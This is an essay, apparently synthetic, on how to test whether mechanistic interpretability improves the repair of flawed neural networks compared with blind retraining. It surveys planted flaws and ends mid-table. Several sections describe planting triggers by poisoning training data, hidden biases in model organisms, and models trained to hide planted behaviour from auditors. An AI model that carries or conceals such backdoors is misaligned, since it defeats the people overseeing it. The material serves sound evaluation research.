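# Testing mechanistic repair against blind retraining: how to fix a flawed neural network with and without a diagnosis

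## What is being compared, and why

Developers have two broad ways to correct a fault in a trained neural network. In mechanistic repair, they study the network's internals to find which parts produce the fault, then aim the fix at those parts. In blind retraining, they skip that study and train the network further on examples of better behaviour. Retraining is the usual practice. Researchers disagree about whether studying the internals first leads to better repairs, and whether the improvement justifies the extra work. An experiment could settle this for at least some faults.

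Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open language model from Meta, can answer "9.11" when asked which is bigger, 9.8 or 9.11. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) traced this error to a single layer of the model. Two teams could each try to remove it, using the same examples of the error with the correct answers, the same computing time and the same number of working days. One team would also get a report on the internals that produce the wrong answer. Someone outside both teams would then test the two repaired models on number comparisons that neither team had seen, and on ordinary tasks that the original model did well. Any difference between the scores, apart from luck, would be the effect of the report.

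### What there is to change inside a network

A neural network does arithmetic in layers, each of which works on the output of the layer before. The weights, or parameters, are numbers that are set during training and then stay fixed; Llama-3.1-8B has about eight billion of them. Activations are the temporary numbers that the layers compute for one input. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the weights as implementing algorithms that transform the activations, step by step, into an output. A repair can therefore change the weights permanently, or leave them unchanged and alter the activations each time the model runs.

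At each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the activations for a word form a list of 4,096 numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across the list. Some directions track a recognisable property of the text, such as flattery or the use of French. A common way to find one is to take the average activations over inputs that have the property and subtract the average over inputs that lack it. Steering changes the model's behaviour by adding a multiple of a direction v to the activations h, so that the model continues its calculation with h + αv. A positive α strengthens the property and a negative α weakens it. Steering doesn't change the weights, so turning it off restores the original model.

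Individual neurons are poor units to study, although they are a more obvious choice than directions. Sharkey and colleagues call them polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron responds to several unrelated things, and report the same problem with attention heads, the units that move information between the words of the input. One attempt to get around this problem is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate, simpler network that re-expresses each list of activations as a small number of active features drawn from a very large set, in the hope that each feature has a readable meaning. The SAE Sandoval used has 32,768 features and allows 50 to be active at once.

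Fine-tuning updates a trained model's weights by training it further on additional data. People choose the data and settings, and the training procedure determines how much each weight changes. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that trains fewer numbers. It freezes a large table of weights W and trains a small addition BA, so the model uses W + BA, where B is a tall, narrow table and A is a short, wide one. If W is a square table with 4,096 rows, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With 32 columns in B and 32 rows in A, the two together hold about 262,000, or one sixty-fourth as many.

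Any of these tools can be used for blind retraining or for mechanistic repair, depending on what the team knew when it chose how to apply the tool. A team that applies LoRA to every layer by default is retraining blind, but the same team is carrying out a mechanistic repair if it applies LoRA to layer 10 alone because a study of the network's internals pointed to that layer.

This research often studies emergent misalignment, broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow bad data, because experimenters can produce it on purpose. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks answered with insecure code. The model then gave misaligned answers to selected questions unrelated to code 20% of the time, compared with 0% before fine-tuning. In *Not All Misalignment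 Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) also require that both the prompt and the harmful content fall outside the training domain, and they exclude a plain loss of competence. It is unclear how general the effect is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that it was consistent in only 2 of 12 open models and that stopping the fine-tuning early avoids it in most cases, a remedy that Betley and colleagues had doubted.

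### Three claims that papers run together

A repair experiment has four parts. The flaw is a specific unwanted behaviour. The mechanistic diagnosis is a claim about which internal parts or representations of the network produce the flaw. The repair is a change to the model, and the score measures how much of the flaw is left and how much good behaviour the repair broke.

The diagnosis takes the most labour of these. In what Sharkey and colleagues call reverse engineering, researchers break the network into components, propose a function for each, and test each proposal. They may also start from a concept, such as "larger number", and look for the components that correspond to it. Either way, the diagnosis is a hypothesis that may be wrong. Sharkey and colleagues warn that probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a concept from the network's activations, detect correlations and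 may miss the variable that causes the network's behaviour.

Someone who reports a successful mechanistic repair may be claiming any of three things:

- The diagnosis is true. The parts it names do produce the flaw.
- The diagnosis helps the repair. People who have it make a better fix than the same people would have made without it.
- The repair beats the cheapest alternative. For the same outlay, nothing simpler would have done as well.

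Each claim needs its own evidence. Researchers can test whether a diagnosis is true without a rival team, by intervening on the parts of the network it identifies and seeing whether the flaw changes as predicted. Testing whether the diagnosis helps requires a second team that works without it. To compare the method with the easiest alternative, researchers need a rival team that can use whatever a sensible developer would try first, which may be very different from the mechanistic method without its diagnosis.

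In practice, too, one of these claims can be true while another is false. Suppose the report on the 9.11 error is entirely correct, but the attention heads it names also do other jobs. Any edit to them would then break something, and the team with the report might do best to set it aside and retrain without it. A false diagnosis can also precede a good repair. It might lead the team to train one layer instead of all of them, which might preserve some good behaviour whichever layer they picked. Even when a diagnosis is both true and useful, the repair can be a waste of money. Sandoval found that the same Llama model compares 9.8 and 9.11 correctly when the question arrives in a plain declarative format, without the chat template. For a developer who controls the prompt, rewording it could cost less than either team's repair.

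### The dispute

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that mechanistic interpretability, which tries to find the neurons and circuits (groups of connected components) that carry out a model's tasks, has yielded little and should get fewer resources. They argue partly from principle that large models are complex systems, like the weather, which meteorologists do not forecast by following molecules. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind is about a paragraph long. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, they reason, a far smaller model would probably have been enough. A short explanation also has to leave out edge cases, where they think risks often arise.

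The rest of their case is the field's poor track record. Pictures of what individual neurons in image classifiers respond to looked promising in 2015, but many neurons turned out to respond to several unrelated things. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly drove a decision, barely changed when researchers set whole layers of the model to random values. A neuron in the language model BERT appeared to have one clear meaning on one dataset and a different one on another. Google DeepMind spent months tracing one task through Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, but the components it identified performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages, and in March 2025 DeepMind announced that it was giving work on them lower priority. Hendrycks and Hiscott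 call the returns "roughly nonexistent".

The argument about length applies most strongly to a complete account of a model, and a repair needs much less than that. A report on why a model misorders two decimals can leave out nearly everything else the model does, and might well fit in a paragraph. The problem of edge cases is harder to avoid, since a fix built on a simplified account could work on the inputs that the researchers studied and fail on similar ones. The track record consists mostly of explanations that proved false or incomplete, and the sparse autoencoder result concerns detection. These results are a reason for low expectations about repair, but none of the studies measured repair or compared a team that had a diagnosis with one that did not.

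Hendrycks and Hiscott criticise the neuron-by-neuron study of networks but favour representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity spread across many neurons and then strengthens or suppresses them, as steering does. They say this approach has already made models more honest and more resistant to adversarial attack. A direction that produces a flaw is an internal representation, so a fix aimed at that direction is a mechanistic repair under the definition above. If such a fix beat blind retraining, the result would support the use of internal information in general, but it would not vindicate the neuron-by-neuron approach.

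In reply, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) accept in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that much interpretability work has had no practical effect, and they propose to judge it by the actions it makes possible. They call work actionable if it produces insights about a model that "inform or guide *actions* toward non-interpretability objectives". Insights are findings about how a model represents or processes its inputs, or methods that clarify its behaviour. Actions are human decisions that people would not have made without the insight. The direct way to check this counterfactual condition is to have a second team work without the diagnosis. Orgad and colleagues grade actionability by concreteness, meaning how exactly the work specifies the action, and by validation, meaning how much evidence there is that the action helps.

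Repair is one of the five areas where they expect interpretability to have an advantage. They argue that retraining a flawed model is expensive and may have unintended side effects, whereas someone who knows which components are responsible can change only those. They add that this kind of repair is "not yet fully practical". Their criteria for success also separate the three claims. An explanation should pass intervention tests, the resulting fix should leave unrelated behaviour intact, and the fix should perform well compared with ordinary methods such as prompting or a small LoRA adapter. Comparing interpretability methods only with one another, they say, amounts to "grading on a curve". They report that in AxBench, a benchmark for steering language models, prompting and fine-tuning often outperformed the interpretability methods. They also say that many lines of interpretability research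 lack decisive evidence that they beat the alternatives.

The most specific promise about repair comes from a research agenda, *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, in which Barez describes a system for experts such as doctors. When the expert objects to an answer, a software agent turns the objection into a hypothesis about the model's internals. The agent then locates the responsible components, predicts the side effects of possible edits, picks one, applies it permanently and checks the result. Barez expects such edits to need fewer examples than ordinary fine-tuning, because they are confined to a small, well-chosen part of the space of possible weights. The agenda has no results yet. Even people sympathetic to the field consider it an open question whether understanding models makes them safer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) build a long survey, *Understanding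 AI from the Inside*, around that question, and say it is unclear whether current methods suffice for the failures that behavioural tests handle badly.

Some researchers defend interpretability as basic science, arguing that nobody can tell in advance which techniques will prove useful. A repair contest cannot refute that argument.

The arguments of Hendrycks and Hiscott and of Orgad and colleagues imply predictions about this comparison, though neither group states them explicitly. A sceptic should expect the team with the circuit-level report and the team with only examples to do equally well when both use the same resources. If the team with the report does better on the kind of input that the diagnosis covered, its advantage should shrink on unfamiliar inputs, where the edge cases the diagnosis omitted begin to matter. A more extreme sceptic would also expect a made-up report in the same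 format to help as much as the real one.

A proponent should expect the report's main benefit to be the same reduction in the flaw from fewer examples, with less damage to everything else. With thousands of good examples, blind retraining may remove the flaw just as completely, and a proponent could accept this and still predict that it does more damage to other behaviour. With a dozen examples, the team with the report should do clearly better. The two camps therefore disagree most about repairs made with little data, and about what happens to the behaviour that nobody was trying to change.

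## Choosing the flaw: planted or naturally occurring

The experimenter can give the two teams a natural flaw to repair or plant one in a sound model. A natural flaw, such as the 9.11 error, arises in ordinary training, and nobody knows its cause in advance. Researchers call a model with a planted flaw a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people. Planting a flaw makes the exercise less realistic, but the experimenter then knows at least part of the answer and can mark the teams' work against it. How much of the answer the experimenter knows depends on how the flaw was planted.

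### Ways to plant a flaw

The most direct way to plant a flaw is to change the weights by hand. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues imitated a coding accident by resetting the weights of a trained image classifier, VGG-16, to their untrained starting values, layer by layer from the top down. An experimenter who does this knows both the cause of the flaw and its exact location. The oracle repair, an exact reversal by someone who knows what changed, is to copy the old weights back. At least one repair experiment has used known damage to the weights. The method suits crude damage better than subtle misbehaviour, because few people could produce a specific misbehaviour by setting individual weights.

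Fine-tuning on bad data can produce such habits, and Betley and colleagues used it to produce emergent misalignment. The experimenter knows the training data and can calculate how much every weight changed, but doesn't know which changes produce the flaw. The oracle repair is to restore the weights from before the fine-tuning, which with LoRA only requires removing the trained addition. Emergent misalignment is an awkward case because no one trained the model directly on its broader misbehaviour. The experimenter's knowledge of the cause is limited to which data came before the flaw.

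A third method adds a trigger, a feature of the input that switches the flaw on. Casper, Li and colleagues, in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), planted triggers in ResNet50, another image classifier, by tampering with a small share of its training images. To make forks a trigger, for example, they relabeled images that happened to contain a fork as "cicada", altering about one training image in 1,500. The experimenter knows what triggers the flaw and what the model will then do, but not which weights are responsible. Restoring the earlier weights is again the oracle repair, but it may set an unfairly high standard, because besides removing the triggers it would also recover the 2.9 percentage points of accuracy on clean images that ResNet50 lost when they were planted.

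The experimenter can also teach the model a hidden rule. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct three biases in answering medical questions: towards diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, towards aggressive treatment for young patients, and towards low doses for Asian patients. For each bias they generated 1,500 training questions that mentioned the relevant trait and 500 that omitted it and had the ordinary answer marked as correct, so that the model would apply the bias only where the trait appeared. The Pando benchmark uses similar hidden rules, such as when to buy a car. The experimenter can work out the flawed answer to any new question, and the oracle repair is to remove the LoRA adapter that carries the rule. But the rule describes only the model's behaviour, and a network could implement it in many different ways.

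Only a change made by hand gives the experimenter a known correct answer against which to check a mechanistic diagnosis. With the other methods, the experimenter can check whether a team has correctly described the trigger or the rule, but has to intervene on the components to check which are responsible, just as with a natural flaw. Even knowing exactly what was damaged doesn't determine where to make the repair, since a change to one layer might compensate for damage in another.

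### Two early tests with planted flaws

Researchers have used planted flaws mostly to test diagnosis. Adebayo and colleagues tested which kinds of defect saliency maps could reveal. They reset model weights, trained one classifier on pictures in which every bird appeared against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest, trained another with 10% of its labels flipped, and showed models images unlike any in their training data. The maps correctly marked the background as important to the model that had learned to rely on it. They were little use for finding mislabelled training images, because the map for such an image looked much the same whether the model had learned the right label or the wrong one.

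The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers. The participants saw pictures of dogs, the model's predictions and one of three types of saliency map, and rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend the model for sale. The median ratings for a sound model were 4, 4 and 3 across the three map types. A model trained on wrong labels got 1, 2 and 1, but participants who rejected it did so overwhelmingly because its predictions were wrong. Participants rejected models with reset weights and models tested on unfamiliar breeds for the same reason.

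The model that relied on backgrounds got 2, 2 and 3. Most participants noticed that its map highlighted something unexpected, yet some still recommended the model, and with one type of map its median was no lower than the sound model's. Since participants always saw a map, the study could not measure what the maps added to the predictions alone. Adebayo and colleagues also point out that people might rely less on predictions when they know less about the subject than they do about dogs. The result is a reason for a repair experiment to avoid flaws whose cause is obvious from the model's answers, because the blind team can see those answers too and a diagnosis would add little.

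Casper and colleagues tested feature-synthesis tools, which construct new images that produce a chosen response in a network. A person can then look at the images and guess what causes the response. These tools don't need a dataset that already contains the trigger. The team planted 12 triggers: four small patches pasted into the image, four visual styles applied to the whole image, and four everyday objects. They divided 1,000 participants into ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw the output of one tool, and the tenth saw the output of all nine. For each trigger, participants chose from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

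Participants answered correctly 47% of the time with the best single tool, which adjusts the internal settings of an image generator. The group that saw everything was right 49% of the time, and two of the tools did no better than guessing. With the best tool, participants identified the object triggers about 80% of the time, the patches about half the time and the styles 12% of the time. The objects were the easiest to identify but the least reliable triggers, causing the planted error on 31% to 43% of images, compared with more than 90% for the patches. A flaw that appears more often is therefore not always easier to diagnose, although the question format may explain some of the gap, because the options were words for the objects and pictures for the other triggers.

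Casper and colleagues tested 16 saliency methods on the same network, using images that already contained a patch trigger. Most struggled to locate the trigger better than a simple edge detector did. They warned that planted triggers tend to create unusually strong associations, so finding them may be much easier than debugging a real model. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) describes a follow-up contest that added four secret triggers for entrants to identify, and it calls tests of this kind "a basic sanity check".

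More recent work uses language models in auditing games, in which researchers hide a behaviour in a model and measure whether a tool helps an investigator, often an AI agent, uncover it. *AuditBench* (2026) reports that its models often revealed their planted behaviour when asked about it, so the researchers trained them not to. A repair experiment would have the same problem, since a blind team could also ask the model. Auditing games also stop once the investigator has described the behaviour. Casper and colleagues suggested trojan removal as a future benchmark, but their study, like that of Adebayo and colleagues, measured only whether people could recognise a flaw.

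### How narrow fine-tuning gives itself away

A planted flaw may be unusually easy to diagnose because of how the experimenter planted it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 fine-tuned language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six showed emergent misalignment, six were trained to give hints about a secret word, and one had developed a preference for cats after training on lists of numbers.

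The researchers ran each model and its original on 10,000 passages of text unrelated to the fine-tuning. At the middle layer, for each of the first five tokens (words or parts of words), they calculated

δ = average of (h_fine-tuned − h_original),

where h is the list of activations. If fine-tuning had changed the model only on the relevant topic, δ should have meant little on this text. Instead, when the researchers translated δ into the tokens it most strongly suggested, between 20% and 80% of them were related to the fine-tuning. Steering with δ also made the models write text like their training data. The cat model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with something about "cat coffee".

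An AI agent based on GPT-5 then tried to work out the purpose of each model's fine-tuning. The agent identified the broad purpose for 91% of the models when it had the tokens, samples of steered text and five chances to question the model, but only 39% when it had no information about the internals, even with 50 chances. Specific details were harder to identify. The agent scored at least 4 out of 5 on them for 30% of the models with the tokens and steered text, and for 1% without them.

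Minder and colleagues also tested whether these traces affect the model's predictions. They replaced only the part of the activations that lay along δ with the corresponding part from the original model. All three models they tested became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two became better at predicting ordinary text. The third had changed so much that they could not separate the effect of the trace from general disruption. They suspect the traces come from a form of overfitting, because when every training example shares a theme, a constant push towards that theme reduces the model's errors during fine-tuning.

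An operation like this could serve as a mechanistic repair. A team whose report identified δ could suppress that one direction and perhaps remove much of the flaw, but it would win because of an artefact of the planting. Natural flaws may have no such direction. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace after broad training of the kind that turns a model into a chatbot, and only weaker traces after fine-tuning on a moderately wide subject.

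Comparing the flawed model with the original creates another difficulty, because a team that has the original can submit it as the repair without needing a diagnosis. The experimenter therefore has to withhold the original from both teams. Even then, a diagnosis that someone else made using the original contains information that nobody would have about a natural flaw. The model from before chatbot training might be a fairer reference, since a developer could plausibly have kept it. When Minder and colleagues used that version for ten of the false-fact models, the agent did about as well as before.

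### Planting a less conspicuous flaw

Minder and colleagues recommend mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data. With one unrelated document for every ten about the false facts, the traces became much weaker, and with equal numbers of each, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5. But the models also learned the false facts less firmly, especially one small Llama model. Some of the apparent improvement could therefore have come from planting a weaker flaw.

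*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) controlled for this by planting the same flaw in several ways and adjusting the training so that each version showed it about equally often. The study used seven training methods and three harmless quirks (false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food and a habit of bringing up submarines in military discussions). Its main diagnostic tool was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In eight comparisons with equal amounts of quirk data and unrelated data, mixing the two made the quirk harder to detect in two, easier in two and no different in four. Another tool, the logit lens, which translates activations directly into words, tended to detect less after mixing, though many of its results were too weak to interpret. Mixing may still help, but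 an experimenter cannot assume that it has worked.

Two other methods hid the quirks more consistently. In one, Szablewski and colleagues modified part of the data for a normal stage of the model's training. In the other, distillation, they trained a fresh model on answers written by a model that already had the quirk. Activation oracles identified the quirk in 16% of tests on distilled models, compared with 41% for models trained directly. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning data often has an unnatural style that leaves detectable traces in the model, and that training on another model's ordinary answers avoids this. When the flaw enters during a normal training stage, the oracle repair takes more compute. Going back to the weights from before that stage would also discard what the stage was meant to teach, so the right reference is a second model put through the same stage with unmodified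 data.

Wang and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning does not always leave readable traces. They trained their medical models to give only the biased answer, with no explanation, and the models scored at least 0.989 on a scale where 1 means nothing about the planted bias can be read from the activations. They advise against adding chat data in such cases, because it made the models' written reasoning less like the original model's in all six of their comparisons. They prefer direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, to ordinary fine-tuning on model answers. In their tests, DPO preserved more of the model's medical knowledge.

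They also recommend moving the finished model part of the way back towards the original, using the weights

W = (1 − q)W_original + qW_flawed,

where q = 1 is the flawed model and q = 0 is the oracle repair. In one model with the age bias, the bias stayed at full strength down to q = 0.8 and fell below the required level only at 0.6 or less. Moving towards the original meanwhile restored much of the medical accuracy that the planting had cost.

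Careless planting can make diagnosis harder as well as easier. When Wang and colleagues re-examined 19 of the models from *The Model Organism Lottery*, the logit lens revealed more about the quirk in models that had kept more general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Among their own medical models, race-bias models with better medical accuracy revealed more about the bias, but gender-bias models with better chat quality revealed less. These correlations don't show that the damage caused the difference, but an experimenter who plants a flaw carelessly can't know which team will benefit.

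The experimenter should therefore plant each flaw in several ways, at the same strength, and report the results for each version. Before either team starts, the experimenter should also measure how often the flaw appears with and without its trigger, and how well the model still does everything else. Otherwise, damage from the planting might be mistaken for damage from the repair.

### Flaws that nobody planted

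Natural flaws avoid these artefacts, but the experimenter doesn't know their true cause in advance. Interventions can test Sandoval's claim that the 9.11 error comes from a single layer, but we have no record of how training produced the error. It may also have several causes. A model might compare the digits after the decimal point as whole numbers, and it might also have been trained on many software version numbers, where 9.11 comes after 9.8. A repair that dealt with only one of these causes would leave some errors, and the experimenter might not be able to tell whether the diagnosis was wrong or incomplete. Natural flaws also have no oracle repair. An earlier version of the model may not have the flaw, but it will also be missing everything the model has learned since.

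However, natural flaws are the ones developers need to fix, and success with planted flaws may not carry over to them. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether interpretability tools that help with implanted behaviours also help with naturally occurring ones.

The experimenter's choice of flaws can also decide the result. Suppose a laboratory lists 40 natural flaws and its tools produce a clear diagnosis for eight of them. On those eight, the team using the tools removes 20 percentage points more of the flaw than the blind team does. On the other 32, the team using the tools wastes time on poor leads and does 5 points worse. A paper covering only those eight would report an advantage of 20 points, but the average over all 40 is (8 × 20 − 32 × 5) / 40 = 0. This can happen without dishonesty, because researchers naturally write about the cases they managed to understand.

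The choice of flaw can also disadvantage the blind team. The flaws that remain in a released model include those the developer tried and failed to remove by retraining. A sample made up mostly of such flaws would make retraining look less effective than it is.

A few rules would reduce these problems:

- Fix the list of flaws before anyone examines the model's internals. It could come from user complaints, public bug reports or the questions that the model gets wrong on a standard test.
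- Decide which flaws qualify by looking only at behaviour. For example, the flaw might have to appear in at least 20% of relevant prompts, and a person who knows nothing about its cause should be able to score it.
- Exclude flaws that researchers used to develop the diagnostic tools, and choose at random from the rest. If the list covers very different kinds of failure, such as arithmetic errors and flattery, draw some from each.
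- Count every flaw drawn. A team that fails to find a diagnosis still has to submit a repair, and its score stays in the average. Clinical trials do the same when they count patients who stopped taking the drug.

Under the last rule, the average measures what a developer would gain by adopting mechanistic repair as a policy, including the cases where the diagnosis fails. The experimenter can also report the result for only those flaws whose diagnosis passed an intervention test, which comes closer to showing whether a correct diagnosis helps. Reporting only that result would bring back the selection problem.

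Planted flaws need similar rules. Casper and colleagues chose at random which wrong answer each trigger would produce, but they picked triggers that members of the public would easily recognise. That was reasonable for a study with human participants, though it probably made the tools look more useful than they would be for less recognisable flaws.

### What each kind of flaw can establish

| Flaw | What a repair experiment can establish | What it cannot establish |
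|---|---|---|
| Weights changed by hand | Whether the diagnosis found the damage, and how close each repair comes to an exact reversal | Whether the same tools could locate a flaw that training spread across many weights |
| Fine-tuning on bad data | Whether a diagnosis helps to remove learned behaviour, with the earlier model as a reference | Whether the diagnosis would help as much without the traces of narrow training |
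| Trigger | Whether the repaired model behaves properly when the trigger is present, and as before when it is absent | How well the repair method would work on a flaw with no single trigger |
| Hidden rule | Whether a team identified the rule, and whether the repaired model still follows it in new cases | Which components carry out the rule, unless someone also intervenes on them |
| Natural flaw | Whether a diagnosis helps with the flaws that developers face | Whether the diagnosis covers every cause, and how close the repair comes to the best possible one |

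If an experimenter uses only planted flaws, mechanistic repair might win because of how the flaws were planted. A loss would be hard to explain with only natural flaws, because the diagnosis could have been wrong, or correct but no help in the repair. Planted flaws are the better place to start, because the experimenter can use them to check the diagnostic tools and the scoring before moving on to natural flaws selected by the rules above.

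It would also help to plant a copy of a natural flaw. The experimenter could take a model that compares decimals correctly, teach it the 9.11 error by several methods, and run the same repair contest on the resulting models and on one that acquired the error naturally. If a diagnosis helped much more with the planted errors, the difference would directly estimate how far planting a flaw exaggerates the value of a diagnosis, at least for that error.

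## Building the comparison arms

The simplest comparison has two arms. One team edits the model using a mechanistic diagnosis, and the other retrains it without a diagnosis. If the first team wins, the diagnosis may not be the reason, because the teams also used different tools, and a narrow edit may do less damage than retraining wherever the team makes it. To separate the effect of the diagnosis from that of the tool, the experimenter needs other teams that use the same tool with a different diagnosis or none.

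### Six arms

Every repair team starts with the same flawed model and the same examples of the flaw. The arms differ in what else the team receives.

| Arm | What the team receives | What the arm is for |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | Nothing, since the experimenter scores the flawed model as it stands | Gives the starting score |
| Blind retraining | No report | Shows what ordinary practice achieves |
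| Real diagnosis | A report on the internal parts that produce the flaw | Shows what a team can do with the diagnosis |
| Sham diagnosis | A random or wrong report in the same format | Shows whether the content of the report matters |
| Behavioural diagnosis | A report on when the flaw appears, based only on inputs and outputs | Shows whether looking inside the model adds anything to studying it from outside |
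| Oracle repair | A record of how the experimenter planted the flaw, or the original weights | Gives a reference point for planted flaws |

A behavioural diagnosis of the 9.11 error might be that the model goes wrong when the smaller number has more digits after the decimal point, and only in the chat format. Whoever writes the mechanistic report will probably notice such patterns too. The experimenter should either remove them from that report or give them to both teams. Otherwise, the team with the mechanistic report might win because of a pattern that anyone could have found by asking the model questions.

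### A two-by-two example

A mechanistic diagnosis can guide retraining as well as editing, for instance when the experimenter uses it to choose extra training examples that exercise the faulty step. The experimenter can therefore vary the tool (retraining or editing) separately from whether the repair uses the diagnosis. In the following invented example, each repair gets a score out of 100 for removing the flaw without breaking anything else.

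| Tool | With the real diagnosis | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted edit | 82 | 50 (sham diagnosis) | 32 |
| Retraining | 90 | 80 (no diagnosis) | 10 |

A two-arm experiment would compare the diagnosed edit with blind retraining, 82 against 80, and report an advantage of 2 points. But the diagnosis added 32 points to editing and 10 to retraining. The headline figure is small because editing without the real diagnosis scored 30 points less than blind retraining did:

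82 − 80 = (82 − 50) − (80 − 50) = 32 − 30 = 2.

The two-arm experiment would also miss the best repair, retraining with the diagnosis. Its result would still be 2 points if the diagnosis had added nothing to editing and the edit had also scored 82 with the sham diagnosis.

The 32 points may overstate the benefit. A sham diagnosis can send a team to the wrong part of the network, so some of the difference could come from the sham doing harm. For retraining, the experimenter can check this by running both controls. If retraining scored 80 with no diagnosis and 74 with a sham, the sham lowered the score by 6 points, and the fair estimate of what the diagnosis added would still be 10 points, not the 16 measured against the sham. Editing is harder to check because a team without a diagnosis still needs some way to choose where to edit, such as a default layer or the scripted search used as a control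 in the experiment with known weight damage described later.

### When the location didn't matter

The best-known evidence that a tool can work without its diagnosis comes from editing facts in language models. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied ROME in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. ROME changes a fact by altering weights in one layer. Its developers had chosen layer 6 for GPT-J because causal tracing, a diagnostic method, pointed on average to the early layers.

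Causal tracing works in three steps. The researcher first runs the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and saves the activations. The researcher then adds random noise to the model's representation of "The Space Needle", which in this example cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. Finally, the researcher copies the saved activations from a few neighbouring layers into the noisy run and measures how much of the lost probability comes back:

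tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noisy) / (p_clean − p_noisy).

An effect of 1 means that those layers restored the answer completely, and 0 means that they did nothing.

Hase and colleagues took 652 facts that GPT-J knew and used ROME to replace each with a falsehood, trying nine different layers. If the diagnosis helped, an edit should have worked best in a layer where tracing had located the fact. The correlation between the tracing effect and the edit's success was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

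ROME left little room for a diagnosis to help, since on average it achieved more than 96% of the possible change at every layer tested except the last. However, Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods, including ordinary fine-tuning of one layer or five, and four other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Tracing never explained more than a further 3.2% of the variation. It helped most in an artificial task designed to resemble causal tracing, but even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing results. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that the model gathers in others. If so, causal tracing could correctly identify where a fact is stored and still be a poor guide to where to change it.

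The study covered short factual statements in English and two fairly small models, and its diagnoses identified whole layers. Hase and colleagues thought it unlikely that interpretability would never improve editing. Their result still affects how an experimenter should construct a sham diagnosis, because some layers were better places to edit than others for nearly every fact. A diagnosis of "layer 6" would therefore have beaten a sham diagnosis of the last layer, even though "layer 6" contained nothing useful about the fact in question.

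A better sham is a real report on a different flaw of the same kind. If the experimenter has ten arithmetic flaws and a diagnosis of each, one group of teams can receive the correct reports while another receives the same reports shuffled among the flaws. The shuffled reports name equally plausible layers with equal confidence, so any advantage of the correct ones must come from information about the particular flaw. The experimenter should exclude pairs of flaws with overlapping causes, or the sham will be partly right. For steering, a simpler sham is a random direction of the same length, which the triage study of natural errors, discussed later, used as a control.

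### Later work on localisation

In research on model editing, fine-tuning had a reputation as a weak method that specialised editors easily beat. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) traces this reputation to flawed implementations. After the researchers corrected these and tested which part of the model was best to train, fine-tuning beat the leading specialised editors, and it still worked with 100,000 edits and on models with up to 72 billion parameters. A badly set-up retraining arm can thus make any rival look good. The improved version also trained only part of the model, but the researchers chose that part by trying different positions, which requires no account of how the model works.

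A diagnosis may also go out of date during the repair. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) argues that the circuits for a task shift during fine-tuning, so circuits found beforehand are a poor guide to which weights to train. The researchers got substantially better results on arithmetic when they chose the weights using the circuit found after an ordinary round of fine-tuning, but a real team would have to retrain the model once to find that circuit. The shift should matter more for a team that uses its diagnosis to guide a long training run than for one that makes a single edit.

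*Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) comes closer to the design needed here, because both arms use the same tool. To correct failures of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps, the researchers trained two LoRA adapters for each model on identical data with identical settings. One adapter covered every layer, and the other covered only the layers that their diagnosis had identified as responsible. In a Qwen model, restricting the adapter to layers 24 to 31 reduced the trainable parameters from 15 million to 3.3 million. The results were mixed across five families of models.

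Even a clear win for the restricted adapter would not have shown that layers 24 to 31 were the right ones. Testing that would require a third adapter, the sham arm, on eight layers chosen without the diagnosis. It would take no more compute to train than the restricted adapter did.

### Diagnosis from the outside

A sham arm can show that the content of a mechanistic report helped, but examining the model's answers might have given the same help with less effort. Three studies from 2026 offer evidence on how well such behavioural diagnosis competes with mechanistic diagnosis.

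*LegendBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models that process both images and text can read chart legends. It divided the task into stages: reading the legend, matching each entry to the right line or bar (called binding), extracting a value, and reasoning about the result. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, read legends correctly 75.5% of the time, but its accuracy was only 52.9% on binding and 43.6% on extracting values.

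The researchers fine-tuned two copies of the model with the same training budget, one on randomly chosen LegendBench examples and the other on examples chosen to target the weak stages, especially binding and value extraction. They tested both copies on new LegendBench questions and on ChartQA, a separate set of questions about charts.

| Score (%) | Original model | Random examples | Examples chosen by diagnosis |
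|---|---|---|---|
| All LegendBench questions | 58.0 | 64.5 | 67.7 |
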